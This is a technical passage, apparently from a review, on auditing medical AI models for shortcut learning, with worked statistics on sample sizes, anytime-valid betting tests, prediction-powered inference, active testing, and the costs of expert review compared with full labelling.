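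For each version, they measured two quantities. The first was how accurately a simple predictor could recover age from the representation. The average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average age. The second was unfairness with respect to age:

unfairness = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2

Here b₁ is the slope of a logistic regression that predicts, from age alone, whether the model detects fluid in patients who have it. The slope b₀ comes from the same calculation in patients without fluid, so it describes false alarms. An unfairness of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% in the odds per decade of age.

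On the original data, the rank correlation between how strongly a version encoded age and how unfair it was reached 0.22, which is weak but statistically significant. (The published signs are reversed here so that positive values indicate a shortcut.) Patients with fluid were on average only three years older than the others. When the researchers removed patients until the gap was 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages, it fell to −0.12 and was no longer significant. The test therefore responded correctly when the researchers varied the strength of the shortcut.

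Brown and colleagues say that the method shows whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is. The method also tests a way of training models, so the result may not apply to the model a hospital uses. Only the developer, or someone with the training data, can carry it out. A developer with drain labels could use the same design to train models that encode drains with varying strength and see whether false alarms among patients with drains change. This would complement Zhao and colleagues' comparison of two models, which can't show how much of the improvement came from gradient reversal rather than the other changes.

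### Testing commercial models through their outputs

Paired tests are the most practical option for products with secret internal workings. An early example, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), examined how surgical ink affected an approved melanoma classifier. The ink, gentian violet, led to more false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019). Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues add that adding markings to an image could reverse the network's classification. The classifier may have changed since 2019, but a clinic could repeat the test on a current product with a pen and a camera.

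For general-purpose models that answer questions about medical images, an auditor can also remove the legitimate evidence and measure how well the model performs without it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. *Nature Medicine* published the stress tests in June 2026, and Topol (2026) also listed Claude 3.5 when announcing them. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are more useful for judging the tests than the products now on sale.

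Each multiple-choice question combined a short patient description with one or more images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The written description may contain enough information for the diagnosis, so high accuracy without the images isn't necessarily a sign of a shortcut.

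The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on them.

| Change to the options | With image | Without image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| New order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

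Without the images, GPT-5 still did much better than chance. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so the original set of options must have helped it guess. It might have remembered the published questions, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when listed alongside certain others. The shortcut would do little direct harm in a clinic when a doctor describes a case in their own words, without answer options, but it inflates the test scores that a hospital might consider when choosing a product.

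The effect of reordering the options is less certain. Without images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly after the reordering, but with images it answered eight more correctly. Gu and colleagues suggest that the gain may be due to chance. Some of the loss could be too, although accuracy without images fell in every model they tested this way.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer. Refusing is correct when the image is missing, so an auditor should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

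In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues think the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Counting how often a model keeps its original answer after the swap would help distinguish the two explanations. A hospital can run a similar check on its own cases by combining one patient's notes with another patient's X-ray and seeing which one the model's answer matches.

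## How many cases experts must review, and when to stop

The number of cases experts must review depends on what the auditor wants to know. Seeing a suspected cue once may take only five cases, and finding a subgroup where the model fails badly may take one or two dozen. Measuring overall accuracy to within two percentage points can take more than a thousand. The choice of cases also matters, because a sample that suits one purpose can give a wrong answer for another.

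### The chance of seeing a cue at all

Suppose a cue appears in a share p of all cases, and experts review n cases chosen at random. The chance that they see at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n cases lack the cue. For a cue in 2% of cases, 149 cases give a 95% chance of one example. If software has ranked the cases so that half of those at the top contain the cue, five cases give a 97% chance.

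A reviewer can seldom recognise a pattern from one example. The table shows how many cases a reviewer must check to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more examples, and how many to see three or more with the same probability.

| Share of cases with the cue | Cases for one example | Cases for three examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 149 | 313 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 50% | 5 | 11 |

These numbers assume that the reviewer notices the cue whenever it is present. If the reviewer notices it only half the time, a prevalence of 2% is effectively 1%, and the reviewer needs 299 random cases for one example.

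If an auditor reviews 149 random cases and none contains the cue, the formula gives 95% confidence that the cue appears in no more than about 2% of cases. The auditor cannot conclude this from reviewing the top of a ranked list, because the ranking may have failed to place cases with the cue there.

### Why a ranked sample misstates accuracy

A ranked list overrepresents the cases the auditor was looking for, so the model's accuracy on it is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy. In the invented example of 1,000 X-rays, the model is right about 90% of all cases but only 25% of collapsed lungs without a drain. If those made up half of a ranked sample, instead of the 4% they make up of all cases, the model's accuracy on the sample would be about 59%.

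The error can go in either direction. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that choosing the cases a model is least certain about will probably make it look worse than it is, because those cases tend to be harder. An auditor who starts with the most confident predictions, where Koebler and colleagues found the most film markers, will probably make the model look better than it is. The measured accuracy within a subgroup can also be wrong, because the drains at the top of a list may be the most conspicuous ones.

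The simplest solution is to keep two samples, a ranked one for finding cues and a random one for measuring accuracy.

### A fixed sample: the British Columbia Cancer Registry

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an audit of models in daily use that used a fixed-size random sample. The British Columbia Cancer Registry has to decide which pathology reports describe a tumour that belongs in its database. An older, rule-based program flags about 127,000 reports a year, of which about 38,000 do not belong. Experts used to remove these by hand, but the registry gave the task to small language models that classify text.

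The researchers designed the audit as an equivalence trial, which tests whether two treatments differ by less than a chosen margin, rather than whether they differ at all, as an ordinary trial does. They started by assuming that the model and the experts differed by at least two percentage points, and needed enough data to reject that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the model, because the assumption will stand if the sample is too small.

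The researchers calculated the sample size with a standard formula:

N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / δ)² × p × (1 − p)

Here δ is the margin, 0.02, and p is the accuracy the researchers expected of the experts, 0.98. z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable risks of error. The researchers chose a significance level of 5% and a 97.5% chance of confirming equivalence if it held, which makes both values 1.96. The result is 1,506 reports.

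That number depends heavily on the assumed margin and accuracy. A margin of five points would require 241 reports, and an expected accuracy of 90% with the original margin would require 6,915. The formula also assumes two separate groups of reports, but the experts and the model read the same ones, so a formula for paired readings might give a different number.

The registry drew a random sample from the flagged reports and sent it to both the experts and the model. The experts had one minute per report, and their screen did not show whether any software had already assessed it. Hiding this matters because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did.

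The first model failed. It had correctly classified 98% of the reports that belonged in the database and 90% of those that did not on test data, but only 85% and 70% in production. Gondara and colleagues found two main reasons. The developers had deliberately included many unusual non-reportable tumours in the training data, which made it unrepresentative. They had also tuned the model's decision thresholds on a validation set, which produced thresholds that did not suit the real reports. The developers then trained a simpler pair of models on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, and a second audit found these equivalent to the experts.

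The new models' test accuracy was 98% on reportable tumours but 92% on the others, and Gondara and colleagues report similar performance in production. Since 92% is six points below the experts' expected accuracy, the two-point margin is very unlikely to have applied to the non-reportable tumours. The audit covered only reports that the older program had flagged, so it could not detect cancers that the program had missed.

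For an auditor looking for shortcuts, the larger problem is that a random sample of this size can miss a serious failure in a small subgroup. Suppose a cue appears in 2% of reports and the model is 50% accurate on those reports instead of 98%. The sample would include about 30 of them, lowering overall accuracy by only about one point, which is within the margin.

The registry later divided the sample into twelve parts, about 126 reports a month, because experts could not spare the time all at once. It uses the monthly figures as an early warning and runs the full analysis at the end of the year. No single month's figure should be treated as conclusive, because running an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on the accumulated data after each of twelve months gives about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

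### Betting against a suspected subgroup

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a test that allows the auditor to look at the results after every case, use them to choose the next case, and stop at any time. It does not estimate accuracy. Instead, it weighs two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that the model reaches a target accuracy, q, in every subgroup above a minimum size.
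- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's search will settle on subgroups below the target within a set budget of cases.

The auditor has found a failure if the evidence goes against the model's hypothesis, and the model has passed this audit if the evidence goes against the auditor's hypothesis.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and names a subgroup in which the model might fail, such as X-rays from one portable scanner. Software draws a random case from that subgroup, and an expert judges whether the model's answer is right. A wrong answer raises the score and a right answer lowers it. The simplest version multiplies the score by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be at a lower accuracy, q − δ, with how probable it would be at the target:

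- after a wrong answer, multiply by (1 − q + δ) / (1 − q)
- after a right answer, multiply by (q − δ) / q

The auditor chooses the separation δ in advance. If the model's accuracy in the subgroup is exactly q, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. The auditor therefore cannot expect to gain by betting against a model with no failing subgroup, whichever subgroups they pick and in whatever order.

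A score with this property is an e-process. If the model's hypothesis is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Checking the score after every case doesn't increase this risk, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can stop and report a failure as soon as the score reaches 20.

### A worked example

Suppose the target accuracy is 0.83, the separation is 0.2 and α is 0.05. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.37 / 0.17, or about 2.18, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63 / 0.83, or about 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would take the score from 1 to 22 and end the audit. The table shows what usually happens at different levels of true accuracy.

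| True accuracy in the subgroup | Typical change in the score per case | Cases needed to reach 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | +29% | Roughly 12 |
| 0.63 | +12% | Roughly 26 |
| 0.75 | −1% | No reliable number |
| 0.83 | −9% | At most a 5% chance of ever reaching it |

In the third row, the subgroup's accuracy of 0.75 is below the target, but the score tends to shrink slightly with each case, so the auditor can't expect to expose the subgroup however many cases experts review. The decline is slow enough that the score can still reach 20 by chance, but this would happen in less than half of 100-case audits. The same problem affects any subgroup with an accuracy between about 0.74 and 0.83.

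A smaller separation helps with mild failures but delays the discovery of severe ones. At a separation of 0.1, it takes roughly 155 cases to expose a subgroup with an accuracy of 0.75, and roughly 18 instead of 12 to expose one with an accuracy of 0.50. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that sets the separation based on the results so far. Another version spreads the bets over many possible starting points, so that losses from when the auditor was still searching count for less.

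The guarantee holds only if the auditor chooses the subgroup before seeing the expert's verdict, draws the case at random from that subgroup, and gets a correct verdict from the expert. If experts marked 5% of the model's correct answers as wrong and 5% of its wrong answers as correct, a subgroup with a true accuracy of 0.86 would appear to have an accuracy of about 0.82, and the test could falsely report a failure.

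The first condition is hard to meet for shortcuts, because identifying the subgroup the model fails on often requires the correct diagnosis. In the invented X-ray example, the model's accuracy is 91% for patients with a drain and 90% for those without. An auditor who bet against either group would lose, even though the model misses 30 of the 40 undrained collapses. The auditor would need to bet against these 40 patients, but nobody knows who they are until an expert has read the X-rays. The auditor could instead look for patients without a drain whose later records show a collapse. They would also need to set the minimum subgroup size below 4% of cases, lower than the 5% Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments.

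### The clinical-notes experiment and what a pass means

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as a patient's housing or drug use. Experts had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 of the 28 fell below the 83% target.

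An automated auditor started with 20 random comparisons and could request up to 400, without being told which categories were weak. After each answer, it retrained a small network to predict where the system would fail, and it used those predictions to choose the next comparison. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84). The version of the test with an adjustable separation and many starting points detected the failure most often and needed the fewest comparisons, apart from an auditor given the weak categories in advance.

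In a separate experiment with artificially introduced faults, an auditor given the fault's location needed only 15–25 cases. This suggests that a good candidate shortcut, found by grouping or by an expert, can greatly reduce the number of cases experts must review. The guarantee against false alarms also covers a person's choices, but all the auditors in these experiments were programs, so the results don't show how quickly a radiologist would find a failing subgroup.

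Passing a model takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a model before the auditor has used the whole budget. Once the budget is used, the bets reverse, so correct answers raise a second score and wrong ones lower it. With a target of 0.83 and a separation of 0.1, a model that is correct on about 95% of the chosen cases would need roughly 47 more cases to pass.

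A pass shows only that the search had not concentrated on failing subgroups by the end of the budget. In the experiment with artificial faults, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed faulty models because they rarely examined the failing subgroups. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass would certify the whole model only if the search were sure to find any failing subgroup eventually and the budget grew without limit. A pass also doesn't cover subgroups below the minimum size, and it can't rule out a shortcut that still gives the right answer, because the bets win only on errors.

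### Combining many machine labels with a few expert labels

An auditor who wants to estimate accuracy can reduce the number of expert labels by adding labels from software. Treating the software's labels as correct would carry its errors into the result. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using the expert labels to measure and remove the software's bias. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator in this form:

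estimate = Ȳ + λ × (F̄_all − F̄_expert)

Ȳ is the model's accuracy on a random sample, according to experts. F̄_expert is its accuracy on the same sample according to the software, and F̄_all is its accuracy according to the software on a much larger set that no expert has seen. The weight λ sets how much the software's labels count.

Suppose experts judge the model right in 88% of 200 cases. By the software's labels, the model is right in 92% of those 200 cases and 90% of 10,000 others. This suggests that the 200 cases were slightly easier than average, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 88 + (90 − 92) = 86%. With λ = 0.5 it falls to 87%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the software's labels are biased.

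How much expert work this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the software's verdicts and the experts'. With many machine labels and the best choice of λ,

expert labels needed / expert labels needed without software ≈ 1 − ρ²

A correlation of 0.7 therefore halves the number of expert labels needed. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the gain from adding machine labels levelled off at about 10 to 20 machine-labelled cases for each expert-labelled one. The formula was slightly optimistic with very small expert samples, so an auditor with only 20 expert labels shouldn't rely on it.

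Chen and colleagues' three medical examples show how much the saving varies.

| What the researchers estimated | ρ² of the best software | Expert labels without software | With software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the shares of two pancreatic cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | Below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

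The melanoma software ranked images reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83, but it saved only 38 labels because just 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. For example, software that detects 80% of melanomas and correctly clears 80% of other lesions would reduce the number of expert labels by 36% if half the images showed melanoma. At a prevalence of 1.8%, it would save about 4%, because most of the lesions it flagged would be benign. Savings are similarly small when an auditor estimates the error rate of a model that is rarely wrong.

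### When the labelling software shares the shortcut

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the labelling software is no more accurate than the model under audit, no unbiased method that relies on random sampling can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half. In the paper's tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the reduction was usually smaller. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an auditor uses.

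Software can reduce the number of expert labels needed further when it is more accurate than the model being audited. If it makes half as many mistakes, it could in principle reduce that number to a quarter. This may be realistic for a hospital that uses a much newer model to audit an old product.

Software that often agrees with experts may still save no expert work. Dorner and colleagues show that software can agree with the true verdicts at almost any rate and still provide no useful information about the model's accuracy. This can happen when the software and the model share a shortcut. Suppose the labelling software also relies on drains, and it agrees with the audited model on 36 of the 40 undrained collapses, including 9 of the model's 10 correct answers and 27 of its 30 misses. The software's labels put the model's accuracy in this group at 90%, when it is really 25%. Because the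 software agrees with correct answers and misses at the same rate, ρ is zero and its labels save no expert work.

Expert labels would still correct the bias, but only if the expert sample included enough collapsed lungs without drains. A random sample of 200 from all patients would contain about eight. An auditor should compare the software's labels with the experts' separately in each suspected subgroup rather than rely on overall agreement. Using software trained on different data from the audited model also helps, although data from two hospitals can contain the same link between drains and collapsed lungs.

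More machine labels can't reveal this kind of bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) makes the same point about language models used as judges to compare texts. Their verdicts alone can't show whether a text won because of its quality or its presentation. The paper's remedies are to collect a few trusted labels or to show the judge the same content in different presentations, much like giving a model the same X-ray with and without a drain.

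### Active testing

Prediction-powered inference normally relies on a random sample of expert labels. Active testing lets the auditor favour informative cases and then corrects for having done so. In the version that *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, software gives each case a score for how useful its label would be, and the chance of choosing a case is proportional to its score. A plain average of the results would be biased, as with a ranked list, so the method weights each case:

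error rate = (1/M) × Σ vₘ ℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

N is the number of cases available, M is the number that experts will label, and qₘ is the probability with which the software chose the mth case. The loss ℓₘ is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. Under purely random sampling, every weight is 1. Suppose an auditor plans to label 100 of 1,000 cases. If the first case was twice as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling, its weight is about 0.55. If it was half as likely, its weight is about 1.9.

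The weighting correction works only if every case has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. If an auditor reviews only the top of a ranked list, the other cases have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for that afterwards. Auditors usually prevent this by choosing a small share of the cases at random.

The best cases to label are those the model is likely to get wrong, so the method needs a second model to predict the errors. If the second model shares the shortcut and confidently classifies undrained collapses as healthy lungs, the method will seldom select them. The estimate remains unbiased, but each undrained collapse in the sample will have a large weight. The estimated error rate could therefore be low in an audit that happens to include none and high in one that includes two.

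Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine the two methods. They replace each loss with

ℓ − λ × (ℓ̃ − R̃)

where ℓ̃ is the loss according to the software's label and R̃ is the average of those losses over all cases. The experts' labels then only have to account for what the software gets wrong, and the auditor chooses cases where that is likely to be large. In tests on tables of data and on images, this gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods.

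Poor software can make the combination worse than active testing alone. If the true and machine-based losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 helps only when the correlation between the two estimates exceeds 0.5, while λ = 0.5 helps when it exceeds 0.25. If the software shares the model's shortcut, the correlation may be below both thresholds. The auditor can also estimate λ from the expert labels as they arrive, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

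Other recent work deals with how to spend a limited budget. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides one budget between machine predictions and expert labels, with an example from monitoring a healthcare model. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses enlarged hearts in a large collection of chest X-rays as an example. It keeps only one study per patient, because several images of the same person are not independent evidence, and leaves out X-rays with an uncertain diagnosis. Leaving out uncertain cases is convenient for testing a statistical method, but in an audit it could remove the cases on which a model is most likely to rely on a shortcut.

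### Randomised expert review

Sometimes an auditor needs a label for every case, for example to know which of 100,000 images contain a drain. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for combining machine and expert labels so that the share of errors in the finished dataset stays small. The method needs expert-labelled cases that are representative of the rest, which is hard to ensure when the cases change over time.

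Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, address this problem by sending a random share of every batch to experts. They developed the method, called CARED, for labelling cells on pathology slides, where the mix of cells changes as a pathologist moves across the tissue. It processes about 500 cells at a time:

1. For each cell, software lists the cell types that remain plausible.
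2. An expert labels a random 10% of the cells.
3. For the other cells, the software accepts its own label if the list contains no more than one type. Otherwise it leaves the cell, with its list, for an expert to resolve later.
4. The software checks how often its lists omitted the expert's label and adjusts a separate threshold for each cell type before the next batch.

The adjustment follows a simple rule:

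new level = old level + γ × Σ (α − miss)

The sum covers the reviewed cells of one type, α is the target error rate, and a miss counts as 1. Suppose the target is 10%, experts review 50 cells of a type, and the lists omit the right answer for 8 of them. The sum is 50 × 0.1 − 8 = −3, so the level falls, the lists get longer, and the software accepts fewer of its own labels. The step size γ sets how fast the level changes.

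On slides of pancreas, lung and ovary, the error rate in the lists usually approached the 10% target, and up to 70% of cells needed no expert review. The amount of review needed varied widely. The software accepted more than 80% of its labels for malignant cells in the lung but almost none for hormone-producing cells in the pancreas, which it labelled less reliably. In another test, on 1,374 colon cells that a person had labelled in 37 rounds, the error rate stayed close to the target with about 137 cells reviewed.

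The guarantee holds over the long run, so the error rate can be well off target in the early batches, and it takes longest to settle for rare cell types. Hormone-producing cells made up 2% of the pancreas slide, so a typical batch added only one to the reviewed sample. All the tests used existing labels, and Zhang and colleagues say a trial during real annotation would measure the savings better.

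The 10% target covers all the cells, not just those the software labelled by itself. If the software accepts 70% of its labels, up to 14% of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. If it accepts only 30%, up to a third of those could be wrong.

Controlling the error rate for each diagnosis also isn't enough to protect the subgroups that matter for shortcuts. If 10% of the labels for 200 collapsed lungs are wrong, all 20 errors could be among the 40 patients without a drain. An auditor could prevent this by treating each combination of diagnosis and cue as a separate class, so that the software must also meet the target for undrained collapses. Because that class would be rare, the auditor would probably have to send more than 10% of the X-rays to experts to get a reliable error rate for it in a reasonable time.

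## What the audit costs compared with full expert labelling

Reviewing fewer cases saves money only if the software and the engineers who set it up cost less than the expert time they replace, and on a small dataset they often cost more.

### A break-even example

The cost of full expert labelling grows in proportion to the number of cases:

full labelling = N × t_full × w

N is the number of cases, t_full is the time an expert needs for each one, and w is the expert's hourly wage. The cost of a human-in-the-loop audit is

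audit = E + n × t_review × w

where E is the cost of the engineering, n is the number of expert reviews and t_review is the time each review takes. E depends little on the size of the dataset, because the same code can process 1,000 X-rays or 100,000. A review usually takes longer than an ordinary label, since the expert has to compare images, describe what they have in common and give a reason for the verdict.

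This estimate assumes that an engineer works for 40 hours at $80 an hour and that an expert who earns $200 an hour does 400 one-minute reviews. It also assumes that full labelling would take the same expert 30 seconds per case. The engineering costs $3,200 and the reviews cost $1,333, so the audit costs $4,533. Full labelling costs $1.67 per case, so the same money would pay for 2,720 labels.

Full labelling is cheaper than the audit when there are fewer than 2,720 cases. Labelling the 1,000 X-rays in the invented example at the start of the audit would cost $1,667, just over a third of the audit's cost. Labelling the 93,203 X-rays available for *Mask of truth* would cost about $155,000.

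The break-even point has two parts:

break-even cases = E / (t_full × w) + n × t_review / t_full

Here the first part is 1,920 cases and the second is 800. Only the first part depends on the expert's wage. Each of the 400 reviews takes twice as long as an ordinary label, so together they cost as much as 800 ordinary labels whatever the expert earns.

### When the saving disappears

The table changes one assumption at a time.

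| Change to the example | Cost of the audit | Break-even point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4,533 | 2,720 cases |
| Engineering takes 100 hours | $9,333 | 5,600 cases |
| Each review takes three minutes | $7,200 | 4,320 cases |
| Two experts do every review | $5,867 | 3,520 cases |
| Experts also label 1,506 random cases | $7,043 | 4,226 cases |
| Experts earn $40 an hour | $3,467 | 10,400 cases |
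| Full labelling takes two minutes per case | $4,533 | 680 cases |
| Laypeople earning $30 an hour do the full labelling | $4,533 | 18,133 cases |

A search for shortcuts can't measure accuracy by itself, so the auditor may add the random sample, which is the size the British Columbia Cancer Registry used for that purpose. With that sample, 100 hours of engineering and three minutes per review, the break-even point rises to about 8,700 cases. Difficult diagnoses lower it, because each label the audit avoids saves more.

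The last row applies when the auditor already suspects a visible cue, such as a chest drain, that people without medical training can label. Using a radiologist's rate for the cost of labelling drains would overstate how much the audit saves.

The example also leaves out the cost of running software on every case. This can be tiny, as with ModelAuditor's fees of under $0.50 per audit, but it is much higher for some work on CT scans. *Taurus* (2026) compares two ways of using language models to outline the aorta, which cost $1.20 and $4.47 per scan. At $1.20 per case, the audit in the example would break even at about 9,700 cases. At $4.47 it would never break even, because an expert's label costs only $1.67. That price assumes a 30-second label, and an expert would need far longer to outline an aorta, so the comparison doesn't count against *Taurus*. Still, an auditor should check the price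 per case before running an agent on a whole archive.

Full labelling also has fixed costs, because somebody has to build a labelling form, extract the images and analyse the results. If that takes 20 hours at the engineer's rate, the break-even point falls from the original 2,720 cases to 1,760.

### Where the hours went in a hospital audit

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) give the best record of an audit's fixed costs in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*. They audited two models at Stanford Health Care that predict whether a patient will die within a year, so that staff can offer to discuss end-of-life care. They measured accuracy and compared subgroups but did not look for shortcuts. To avoid waiting a year or more to learn who had died, they asked clinicians whether a given patient's death within one or two years would surprise them.

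The audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of three departments. Primary care took the longest, at 145 hours.

| Task in primary care | Person-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Organising a gift of chocolates for clinicians who were asked to take part | 26 |
| Asking clinicians for their answers | 25 |
| Calculating the sample size | 25 |
| Getting ethics approval to link patients with their clinicians | 9 |
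| Surveying the people who would decide whether to use the model | 8 |
| Clinicians' answers | 6 |
| Recording the answers | 3 |
| Extracting predictions and presenting the results | 2 |

The clinicians' answers account for about 4% of the time. At the wages in the example, with all other work paid at the engineer's rate, the primary care audit would have cost about $12,300, or $36 for each of the 344 answers. Each answer took a clinician only about a minute, as estimated from a survey of the decision makers. The audit of the cancer service took only 88 hours, partly because two doctors on the research team answered for their own patients, so nobody had to recruit others.

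Forty hours of engineering is probably optimistic, since analysis alone took between 41 and 58 hours in each department. Full labelling may not have taken less work, though. The team would still have needed ethics approval and the models' predictions, and would have had to ask busy clinicians about many more patients.

### How much time software saves per case

Several studies of clinical labelling timed people with and without help from software. None looked for shortcuts, but the labelling resembles the expert's part of an audit.

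Fink, Bischoff and colleagues timed eight radiologists who filled in 14 items for each of 2,923 reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs (*How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, 2026). Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues timed an expert who outlined internal bleeding on 57 CT scans, first without software and then by correcting the software's outlines (*Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, 2023). *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews similar experiments, including one in which a physician outlined hearts. Lu, Burke and colleagues had reviewers read the notes of 160 cancer patients to decide whether immunotherapy had caused a skin reaction (*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, 2026).

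| Task | Without software | With software | What the timing leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling a CT report | 40 seconds | No radiologist time | Writing and maintaining the software |
| Outlining bleeding | 602 seconds | 69 seconds | Labelling the scans that trained the software |
| Outlining a heart | 421 seconds | 122 seconds | Pauses of 20 seconds or more |
| Reviewing notes for a skin reaction | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Developing the system |

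Full labelling can be cheap, as it was for the CT reports. The radiologists took 32.8 hours to label them all, which cost €1,229.50 at their gross wages, or about €37 an hour. Five of the eight radiologists were still in training. Their employer's full costs would be higher, but the low rate suggests that $200 an hour is not a safe assumption for every kind of label.

The best alternative in that study applied fixed rules first and used a language model only for the items the rules couldn't handle. Fees and electricity for the whole set averaged €0.40. At €80 an hour, about 15 hours spent writing the rules would cancel the saving on this batch, though a hospital could reuse the rules on later reports at almost no cost.

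The same workflow got all 14 items right in 98.5% of reports, compared with 95.0% for the radiologists, but the comparison favours the software. To make the reference labels, two senior radiologists corrected only the items that the rules had marked as invalid. The rules' other answers, which the combined workflow kept, counted as correct without a check, so a radiologist who rightly disagreed with one would have been marked wrong. *Who labels best?*, a companion study with the same kind of reference labels, reports an F1 score of 0.92 for the radiologists, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false findings. Filling in 14 items 2,923 times is tedious, so some of the radiologists' errors are probably real, and full expert labelling contains mistakes too.

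For the scans of internal bleeding, correcting the software's outlines instead of drawing them from scratch cut expert time almost nine-fold. A radiologist who did not know where each outline came from rated the corrected outlines slightly higher than the expert's own. But the software was trained on 460 scans already labelled for earlier projects. If an expert had labelled those from scratch at the same speed, the hospital would have had to process about 520 new scans to recover the time.

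The heart figures come from a single physician and compare manual outlining with the last ten of 933 scans, after the software had learned from hundreds of corrections. An auditor who plans to review 400 cases shouldn't base a budget on them. Sporring also warns against assuming that fewer labels take less time. In an experiment on cell images, for instance, a person drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663, but the count doesn't show how long the sessions lasted.

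In the skin-reaction study, Lu, Burke and colleagues report that the software cut review time by about half. Based on the times in the table, which the reviewers estimated in a survey afterwards, the reduction was a third. Accuracy was also higher with the software, with an F1 score of 0.88 compared with 0.77, as was agreement between the two reviewers in a group, with a kappa of 0.82 compared with 0.50. Different people worked with and without the software, and there were only two in each group, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the reviewers. The reviewers weren't dermatologists, and a specialist had to go through all 160 patients' records by hand to provide the reference labels.

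### Selected cases take longer

The cases that software selects for experts are often the difficult ones. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of using expert time to improve written labelling instructions. The study used transcripts of mathematics tutoring, so it was neither a shortcut audit nor clinical work. Six language models labelled 6,595 tutors' remarks, and software selected those on which the models disagreed.

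Checking a language model's proposed changes to the instructions took each of two experts 53 minutes on average. Answering 36 written questions about the disagreements took 179 minutes. Labelling 60 disputed remarks and explaining each choice took 169 minutes, or about 2.8 minutes per remark. The labelling method gave the best results. Language models that followed the instructions it produced matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions the experts had developed over six months of weekly meetings.

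Some of the 2.8 minutes went to writing down reasons, which an audit also needs. The study doesn't show that an outside expert could have got the same result in under three hours, because these two had already spent the six months learning the task.

Estimates of savings often ignore differences in how long images take to label. *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) sensibly divides the expert's time by the number of correct labels. A radiologist who labels 60 images in 30 minutes and gets 54 right takes 30 seconds per image but 33 seconds per correct label. But the calculation uses the same time per image for every method of choosing images. If software halves the number of labels by choosing cases that take twice as long, it saves no expert time.

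### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared a human-in-the-loop shortcut audit with full expert labelling on the same model, measuring both their costs and the shortcuts each missed. The closest studies make only part of this comparison.

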